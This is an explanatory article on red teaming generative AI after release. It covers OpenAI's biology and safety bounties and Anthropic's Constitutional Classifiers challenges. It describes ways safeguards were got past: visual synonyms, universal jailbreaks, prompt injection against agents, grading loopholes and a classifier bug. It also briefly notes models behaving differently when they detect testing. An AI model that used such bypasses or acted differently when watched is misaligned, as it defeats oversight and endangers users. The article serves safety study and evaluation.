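# Red teaming of generative AI models after release, and researcher access programmes

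## What testing after release means, and why it is done

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find and fix its weaknesses. For generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request, it mostly consists of people or programs giving a model hostile or awkward inputs and examining the outputs. Developers do a lot of this testing before launch and continue it after the public has access to the model. Government institutes, academics, paid outsiders and users with no connection to the company also test models after release.

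The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used "red teams" to test classified computer systems. AI developers adopted the term without agreeing on what it covers. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which leaves open who should test, for which harms, and what anyone must do with the results. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed 104 research papers on the subject and found no agreed definition.

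### Benchmarks, monitoring and break-ins

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts and scores the answers, usually by machine, so anyone can rank the models. A red team instead changes its attacks as it goes and concentrates on areas where the model looks weak. Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, points out in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that this makes two exercises hard to compare, even inside one company.

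Monitoring means tracking how people use a product through user complaints, random samples of live answers and flags on suspicious accounts. It can show how often a harm happens, but it can't detect an attack that nobody has tried on that product yet.

A penetration test in computer security succeeds when a hired expert gets into a system that should have kept them out. A chatbot can fail a red team without any break-in, by giving a legitimate user instructions for causing serious harm. The two kinds of testing have become more alike with the arrival of agents, which are models that developers equip with tools and let act over many steps. A red team for an agent looks for a harmful *action*, in the wording of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), rather than the harmful text it would look for from a language model. The characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection,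 in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user's interests.

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. This rate is easy to misread. According to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI has cautioned that what adversarial testers find depends on their methods, access and resources, and does not show how frequent the problem is in real use. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, gives the same caveat about its results. A team that breaks a model in 30 of 100 attempts has not shown that 30 in 100 users, or even 30 in 100 attackers, would do so.

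### What there is to attack, and how fast it can change

A generative AI product that the public knows by one name consists of a model and several components around it. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, and developers layer safeguards in the hope that one will block what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls this defence in depth. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so it is a far more serious finding than one bad answer.

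Ofcom lists the possible fixes but not how long each takes, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Part | What it is | What a change requires | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Text the developer places ahead of every conversation | Editing the text and checking for side effects | Hours |
| Account controls | Bans, usage limits, identity checks | A decision for a ban; staff and software for a new vetting scheme | Hours for a ban, weeks for a scheme |
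| Safety classifier, or filter | A smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful | A new threshold or blocked term; or fresh examples and retraining of the classifier | Hours for a threshold, days to weeks for retraining |
| Usage policy | The developer's written rules on what people may use the model for | Drafting and legal review, then matching changes to the filters | Days to weeks |
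| The model itself | The trained weights, including its habit of refusing some requests | More training, then a repeat of the safety tests | Weeks to months |

Developers can also switch a feature off or restrict it to certain accounts, and that takes hours.

Quick fixes tend to be crude. Blocking a word stops the reported request but misses rewordings of it. System instructions are only text, which the model may fail to follow. A hastily tightened filter produces false positives, blocking harmless requests. One developer told Ofcom that classifiers had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content. Changing the model itself is a more thorough fix, but it is slow and can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

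### Why testing before launch is not enough

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, 50 outside experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours attacking it, according to Ofcom, for a total of at most 2,000 hours. A million people who each use a product for one minute use it for more than 16,000 hours in total. Experts are better at finding flaws than the average user, but they cannot test the same range of uses. One of Ofcom's interviewees also said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards, concludes that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

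Even a perfect test would go out of date, because attackers keep inventing new methods. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, identified a jailbreak that worked only because models had started to accept much longer inputs, so a tester could not have found it a year earlier. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% per attempt would be enough to produce that rate. After release, people do try 100 times, and on the same assumption a safeguard that stops 99 attacks in 100 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in that many attempts.

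The product also changes after release. When a developer gives the model a web browser, connects it to email or rewrites its system instructions, the change opens routes of attack that did not exist at launch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a system that passes its red-team evaluation at deployment may fail after a model upgrade. Ofcom advises a new assessment after every major change, including changes made after release.

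Some failures come from uses nobody foresaw, often with no attacker involved. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, showed users a claim that eating rocks can be healthy. Foreseeing uses is harder for companies that sell a model to other businesses, since they must guess what thousands of customers will build. In a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard covered in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and better pre-launch prompts only partly fix this.

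A less technical reason is that companies release models with known problems. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release. Those cases date from 2023 or before, and companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of Voice Engine, a tool for synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. But if companies usually respond to a finding by patching the model and releasing it, somebody has to check after release whether the patches work.

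Testing after release does not replace testing before it, because a flaw found in a live product may already have hurt someone.

### From finding to fix

A tester might find that a doctored web page makes a shopping assistant reveal a customer's address. A report of this flaw is useful only if it records the model version, the settings and the full exchange. Majumdar and colleagues want standard report forms, like those used in ordinary software security, and coordination centres that pass each report to every developer concerned, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

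Next, staff try to reproduce the attack. Models give varying answers to the same input, so a single success or failure tells them little, and they have to run the attack many times and count how often it works. They also try variations to learn whether they have a single bad answer or a universal jailbreak.

The next step is to rate severity. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the testing vendor Scale AI, recommends scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back. A malicious request that yields a useless answer then ranks below one that yields working attack code. The paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which matters in computer security because most people asking for help are defenders. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a flaw that takes more than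 20 exchanges to trigger, because ordinary users do not behave that way. That reasoning is sound for accidental harm but weak for deliberate misuse. Another expert complained to Ofcom that bad actors may spend hours on such attempts, while red teams cannot.

The developer then picks a fix from the parts in the table, or decides to live with the flaw. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has findings sorted into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. For the shopping assistant, the immediate step might be to cut off its access to customer records, and the structural one to redesign how it treats text from strangers. (How a developer retrains a classifier comes up with Anthropic's paid attacks.)

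Retesting means running the original attack again, along with variants of it and a batch of harmless requests to see what the fix has broken. A developer's announcement of a fix is no substitute for retesting. In 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard produced false narratives at the same rate as five months earlier, although both developers had reportedly strengthened their safeguards in between.

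The attack now goes into a permanent test set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) splits testing into an exploration stage, where testers hunt for failures, and a consolidation stage, where a selection of those failures become repeatable tests. Every later version has to pass these tests before release, so that old flaws do not return unnoticed. But a permanent set, like any benchmark, misses new kinds of failure, so a developer also needs tests that adapt to earlier results. In the *CART* experiments, adaptive tests found more failures than replays of fixed prompts on every model that had a baseline for comparison.

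Testers sometimes find behaviour that no rule covers. For example, a usage policy may not say whether a shopping assistant can give a seller the customer's address without asking. Testers then cannot agree that they have found a flaw, and the last step is to write the rule. This situation is common, because most of the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed dealt with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. A new rule usually requires more work on the filters, which need examples of what it forbids.

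Outsiders rarely see the whole process, from finding a risk to addressing it. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether developers of models already on the market had dealt with the risks their red teams found.

### Who tests, and with what access

In-house staff know the system best and can test it daily, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release. An outside team may recommend blocking one but usually lacks the power to enforce that recommendation.

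Contractors range from specialists in biology or child safety to crowdworkers. Anthropic once paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and collected nearly 40,000 attacks over eight months. But crowdworkers with half an hour per task look for the flaws that are easiest to find. A bug bounty, a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for reported flaws, rewards persistence instead. When the social media company Snap ran one on its image tools, a member of its safety team said that many of the successful participants did not know much about AI.

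Governments also test models, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, and can bring weapons expertise that companies lack. Academics and campaign groups choose their own questions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, tested six popular chatbots on eating disorders without being invited to. Unaffiliated users find problems by accident or for fun. Some developers forbid outside red teaming and may suspend the accounts of academics, campaigners and users who do it. This has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

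What a tester can learn depends heavily on access. Testing the public product shows what an ordinary attacker would face with every safeguard in place, but when a request fails, the tester may not know which safeguard stopped it. A programming interface lets software send thousands of requests, often without the product's own system instructions. Switching the safeguards off shows what the model would do if they failed, which is what matters for the gravest risks. Access to the model's weights and internal computations lets testers use software to refine attacks automatically and look for hidden faults in some additional ways. Feffer and colleagues found that programming interfaces were the most common form of access, even for experts.

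Two arrangements give outside testers more access. A researcher access programme gives researchers credits, models, permissions or data that ordinary users lack. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

### Models that nobody can recall

The methods above for fixing a live system assume that the developer runs it. Most of the table does not apply to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machine. There are no accounts to ban, and the person running the model can delete the system instructions and leave out the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) does not count output filters among the safeguards specific to open models, because users can trivially disable them. Refusal training is built into the weights, but a modest amount of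 further training on harmful examples can undo it.

A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it, and copies people already have keep working. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined users find copies elsewhere. Businesses that built on the flawed version keep the flaw until they choose to switch to another.

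In a test by Scale AI, a vendor reporting its own results, the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts for cyber misuse, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two. Unlike the makers of the closed models, the open model's maker cannot tighten its filters for all users after release.

So work before release matters more for open-weight models. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. According to one result in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this resists harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Developers can also attack the model as a malicious owner would. OpenAI did this in 2025 by retraining its open gpt-oss models for harm, and reported that the retrained models stayed below its threshold for high capability.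 Red teaming an open model after release can still warn the businesses that run it and help improve its successor. It can also expose weaknesses in similar closed models, though attackers can use it for the same purpose.

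## OpenAI: from DALL·E 2's invited testers to paid safety bounties

OpenAI began using outside red teams with DALL·E 2, an image generator that it previewed to a limited group in April 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's own account of its methods, mentions only preliminary risk assessments for earlier systems such as the text model GPT-3.

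Since then OpenAI has gone from inviting a few researchers to offering $50,000 for a single successful attack. It has mostly kept control of who may test its defences against the most serious harms and what those testers may say afterwards, and much of the criticism is about that control.

### DALL·E 2 and its early users

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Red teamers got past the defences against sexual images by using visual synonyms, Ahmad and colleagues' term for innocent subjects that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system.

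OpenAI opened the April preview to what it called trusted users, who had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible content policy violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded every image, that would make at most 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations.

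The numbers are low, but they come from a small group that OpenAI had picked, and they leave out anything nobody flagged. During those weeks OpenAI improved its text filters and tuned its automated detection, then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. The slow pace also limited how far a new kind of misuse could spread before staff noticed it.

OpenAI also asked early users to flag problematic images and not to share photorealistic ones that included faces. Jang wrote that the company believed this had curbed harm, but did not say how many people complied.

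OpenAI changed the live product in response to a known problem with race and gender. DALL·E 2 had inherited biases from its training data. When OpenAI tried to filter out material harmful to women, the model produced fewer images of women overall, according to the article in the AI Incident Database. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, said in the same article that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias and that much of the work was being open with users about the biases that remained. So the preview began with the problem unsolved, and early users flagged examples.

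*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a partial fix that OpenAI introduced in July 2022. When a prompt such as "firefighter" mentions a person without specifying race or gender, the system produces people who better reflect the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were, after the change, 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That factor does not show how well the fix worked, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI applied the technique to the system around the model and planned to refine it with more feedback.

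### How OpenAI turns findings into tests

In 2023 OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts, so that it no longer had to recruit from scratch before each big launch. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company ran red teaming exercises by late 2024. By then it had published accounts of these exercises for GPT-4, DALL·E 3, the reasoning model o1 and several other systems.

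A campaign starts with threat modelling. Staff work out who might cause harm with the system, how, and to whom, drawing on early test results, past problem areas and the uses they expect. For GPT-4 they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, whereas for DALL·E 3 they were more concerned with misinformation and biased images. Staff then look for people with matching expertise, and also consider age, gender, location and language. Outside experts can widen or sharpen the list of topics, but staff write the first version because they see the early results.

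Ahmad and colleagues count early access itself as a risk because it can give testers an unfair lead in research or business. Early access may also make testers reluctant to fall out with the company.

OpenAI also decides which version of the system testers receive. A model without safeguards gives testers an early view of its abilities, but it is harder to use, and OpenAI may change it substantially before launch. If the model has partial safeguards, testers can try to get past its refusals. Only the released product also has monitoring and policy enforcement.

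Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those checking a particular defence may get a fixed scenario and a set format for their findings. Some use an API, some use the consumer product, and others use a special platform that shows several answers side by side. Testers record the prompt, the response, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why.

OpenAI's staff then check each example against the company's policies. If no rule applies, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do. Red teamers working on GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This raised a risk of fraud and impersonation, and was also unwanted behaviour in a voice assistant. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and built safeguards and a test that detects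 when it uses any other voice.

OpenAI turned a few testers' discoveries about DALL·E 3 into a large, repeatable test. Open-ended red teaming had exposed weaknesses around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these topics, OpenAI took the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them. In DALL·E 3, a language model handles the user's request before it reaches the image generator, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists that model's refusals among the safeguards. The new tests checked whether it refused a forbidden request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable. OpenAI could then easily rerun them on later versions. But because GPT-4 both wrote the extra prompts and marked the results, a type of harm it failed to recognise could be left out of the prompts or missed in the marking.

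Such tests can also show where a new product is worse than an old one. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes tests of prompt injection based on scenarios that red teamers had found. The agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of cases, compared with 89% for the better of two versions of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. On a related test, in which an attacker tries to make the agent fetch and pass on private data, ChatGPT agent resisted in 67% of cases and the same version of Operator in 75%. The tests did not include the further protections that OpenAI released around the new agent's model, such as filters and requests for the user's confirmation.

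OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports that the company also tests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Developers can train against old attacks, so a high score on them is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test that partly addresses this problem. It uses a fixed set of machine-written jailbreaks, half of them from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. However, all the prompts were written by models instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected those earlier models to do worse, and the gap between their scores and the new model's overstates progress against fresh attacks.

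### The biology bounties

Most of the campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe took place before a launch, whereas the bounties concern models that people are already using. OpenAI announced the first bounty for biological misuse on the day it launched ChatGPT agent. The company had decided to treat the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the decision a precaution.

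The terms come from OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and from a notice of 9 July 2026 in which OpenAI (2026) turned the separate rounds into a continuing programme.

| Programme | Applications opened | What participants attack | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent only | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
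| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GPT-5 only | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop application only | Five questions on biology | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | July 2026, with no closing date | Frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

In the first three rounds, a participant had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that made the model answer every question on OpenAI's list when entered in a new conversation. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the prompt also had to avoid triggering the moderation checks around the model.

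OpenAI has good reason to care most about universal jailbreaks, because someone who has one can keep asking follow-up questions, as any real project would require, without finding a new trick for each. Other failures are dangerous too, since a patient attacker could use several prompts or work towards an answer over a long conversation. In the 2025 rounds, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with more than one prompt. The GPT-5.5 terms had no such fixed prize, though OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion.

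The number of questions strongly affects how hard the challenge is. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would clear ten questions about 11% of the time and five about 33% of the time. On that assumption, the same technique was about three times as likely to succeed in the 2026 challenge. The five questions may have been harder than the ten, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

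In each of those rounds, OpenAI promised the full $25,000 only to the first successful entrant. A second team with a different but equally effective method could receive only a discretionary award, even though OpenAI would need to block both methods. Researchers therefore had to decide whether to spend weeks on work that might go unpaid because someone else might already have won.

OpenAI sends invitations to a list of biology red teamers it trusts and also takes applications. For the 2025 rounds, applicants submitted a short record of their work and a 150-word plan. Accepted participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

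OpenAI's July 2026 notice fixed a weakness of the earlier format, in which each round ended while its model might still be in use. Applications are now always open, and the programme is meant to move on to new models as they appear. The programme is also private, and OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes in scope, so the public may not learn which models the researchers are attacking.

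OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these rounds. When it doubled the reward in July, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier ones. Its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" but gives no bounty figures. If nobody has won, the safeguards may be strong, or too few capable people may have tried. It would be hard to tell which without knowing the number of participants and the hours they spent.

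OpenAI has been more open about ordinary software flaws. Its Security Bug Bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, when the company launched a separate safety programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

That separate programme, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March, pays for reports of AI-specific problems that would not count as security vulnerabilities. Anyone can apply. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the submissions and may move reports between the two bounties.

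Much of the scope concerns agents. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that, at least 50% of the time, make an agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. Researchers can also report an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or takes other actions that could plausibly cause material harm. The remaining categories are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information related to the models' reasoning, and ways to get round controls such as account bans. The leaks mainly hurt OpenAI, but getting round a ban could help a dangerous user to return.

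The announcement gives no reason for the 50% rule, but a plausible practical reason is that staff deciding on a payment need to see the attack work within a few tries. The rule is a poor measure of danger. If someone planted hidden instructions on a web page that 10,000 people's agents read, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time would hijack 1,000 of those agents and still fall far short of the threshold. The attacker would lose almost nothing from the failures. OpenAI could keep a threshold for quick payment and still accept less reliable attacks when the possible harm is large.

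General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to return information that is easy to find with a search engine. It directs more serious jailbreak work to private campaigns such as the biology bounties, which have covered only a few models and types of harm. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

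That condition explains much of the narrow scope. A bounty works best when a stranger can demonstrate a flaw, staff can confirm it, and an engineer can fix it. Thousands of reports of mildly offensive answers would take up staff time without leading to a clear fix. The programme therefore favours harms that resemble software bugs. The bias in DALL·E 2 involved no attacker, and OpenAI's early attempt to remove it caused another problem, so a report of the bias would probably have earned nothing under the 2026 rules. OpenAI also finds problems in other ways, including automated attacks on its browser agent, and supports outside studies through its Researcher Access Program, but none of these offers the public a standing reward for reporting diffuse harms.

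In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for conventional security flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, which is less than the reward for a biological jailbreak. An exceptional one can earn more than that reward, at $100,000 before bonuses.

### Who decides, and who can check

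OpenAI shapes what counts as a finding well before anyone submits a report. Its staff set the first priorities for a campaign, write the policies they judge the results against, and choose the questions for the biology bounties. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers and the companies deploying a system may disagree about what is acceptable. When they do, the company's view prevails because it runs the product.

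Some of this is unavoidable. A bounty with no defined target would lead to disputes over payment, and a developer must write its own usage policy. Open-ended campaigns also let testers raise problems that no policy covers, as they did with GPT-4o's imitation of voices. The objection is stronger against the bounties, where a researcher who finds something serious outside the terms depends on OpenAI's discretion. Ahmad and colleagues themselves conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. The bounty terms contain no outside threshold, and OpenAI decides what clears the challenge and whether to reward a partial success.

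OpenAI has a serious argument for secrecy. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that revealing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse. The system card for ChatGPT agent withholds details of successful prompt injections to avoid helping future attackers. The argument is hard to dispute for biology, where publishing a working universal jailbreak would be dangerous until OpenAI had fixed it, and perhaps afterwards, because a variant might work on another company's model.

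But the argument justifies much less secrecy than the agreements impose. Attackers would gain very little from learning how many people took part, how long they worked, whether anyone cleared every question, or how many days OpenAI needed for a fix. If the agreement covers all findings and communications, participants can't publish even these facts about their own work. They also can't ask other experts to review the evidence for a result they think OpenAI wrongly dismissed.

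OpenAI was more open about testing gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its open-weight models. In August 2025 it ran a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, with a $500,000 prize fund, to find new flaws in the model. Anyone could download the model and attack it privately, so a secrecy agreement would have protected little. The company promised a public report and an open set of tests based on the confirmed findings.

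Outsiders have also published results on a closed model without disclosing an attack. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the organisation several versions, including one with the biological classifiers switched off and one with no biological safeguards. Its testers got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later.

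SecureBio had found that an early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while earlier models tested without them had refused more often. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway, but by one layer fewer than OpenAI intended. SecureBio published the finding and the fix on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. OpenAI could let bounty participants publish a similar summary once it has fixed a flaw.

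The broadest criticism is that red teaming can be for show. Feffer and colleagues ask in the subtitle of their 2024 review whether it is a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They object that companies and governments present red teaming as an answer to every risk while leaving unclear who tested what, with which resources, and what happened afterwards, though they don't claim that it is useless. Ahmad and colleagues cite the review when they concede that red teaming alone is not a cure-all.

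OpenAI's record does not fit the harshest version of this charge, because testers' findings led to stronger filters in DALL·E 2, new tests for DALL·E 3 and a rule about voices in GPT-4o. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called the company's biosecurity work on ChatGPT agent an "industry-leading example". But most of the evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI, which chooses which examples to publish, and a company could fix many small faults while ignoring a larger one. SecureBio's report is better evidence because the people who found the fault also confirmed that the new version refused.

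Outsiders cannot yet judge whether OpenAI's biology bounties find anything, because the public has so far seen only the invitations. The bounties offer substantial rewards for a difficult and relevant task, and OpenAI may well have learned a lot from them. Publishing annual counts of participants, successful jailbreaks and completed fixes would let outsiders judge the programme without giving attackers usable prompts.

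## Anthropic's classifiers: paid attacks and what they changed

Anthropic has published much of the information about paid attacks on its systems that OpenAI keeps private about its own biology bounties, including how many people took part, roughly how long they worked and how often they won. Participants attacked Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic's own staff. They are detailed enough to check, and in a few places they support a weaker conclusion than the one Anthropic draws.

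### From written rules to a filter

A classifier learns from labelled examples of what to block and what to let through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic uses language models to write most of these examples. Staff start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that covers both forbidden and permitted content. Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted categories are meant to stop the filter from blocking harmless chemistry.

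A model not trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic creates more examples from these by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests.

Anthropic trained two language models on this material to act as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with Claude, because a coded answer might get past a filter that checks only answers.

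The output classifier works while Claude is still writing, since users expect to watch an answer appear. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, every partial answer carries the label of the whole. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, training mainly minimises this sum over an answer of T tokens:

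error = Σ (k = 1 to T) BCE( y, p(y = 1 | first k tokens) )

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions. During training, p gradually changes from the estimate at token k to the highest estimate up to that token. This matches the filter's behaviour in use, where one high estimate permanently stops the answer.

Lowering the threshold stops more attacks and blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's first big test used a very cautious setting.

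### The 2024 bounty

In 2024 Anthropic announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would pay for universal jailbreaks. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

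Participants had two months to find one technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons. A language model compared each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model usually gave. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. The top reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, mostly for partial successes.

Anthropic usually cites a figure of "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

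None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. One report had seemed completely successful until staff found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. More training would not have fixed the error, because it was in the code around the classifier.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal on his weblog, writing that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still show "concerning gaps". Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because a beginner would need reliable help with many steps. If a jailbreak gave detailed help with each step 60% of the time, the success rate of their best participant, it would give detailed help with all of ten independent steps about 0.6% of the time. But Willison has a point, because if only two steps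 are hard to look up elsewhere, a jailbreak that covers those two is very dangerous.

The choice of questions also affected the result. Over 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. The attackers had reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or had got very long answers that earned points by sheer volume.

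The larger problem with this round is that the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. No company could sell such a product, so the result shows only that a filter can be very hard to beat when it refuses that much.

### What a false positive rate of 0.38% means

Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Running them took 23.7% more computing power. The share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

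A filter with a false positive rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000 of every ten million harmless requests. If another 100 requests come from people who want a chemical weapon and the filter catches 95, the blocked requests include 400 harmless ones for every dangerous one. A single block is therefore very poor grounds for banning an account, even when the filter is good.

The 0.38% increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student could run into the filter repeatedly even if most users never did.

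### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the new kind of filter. The challenge had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. More people probably tried, because Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as people who had got past the filters on the first question.

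Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a team) did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. It considered another a borderline case, in which the participant had fed the model parts of an answer and adapted the technique to several questions. The other two had cleared every level without a general technique. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes and paid the four a total of $55,000.

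Two features of the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be on a live product. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. Even so, Anthropic estimated that each winner needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50 hours.

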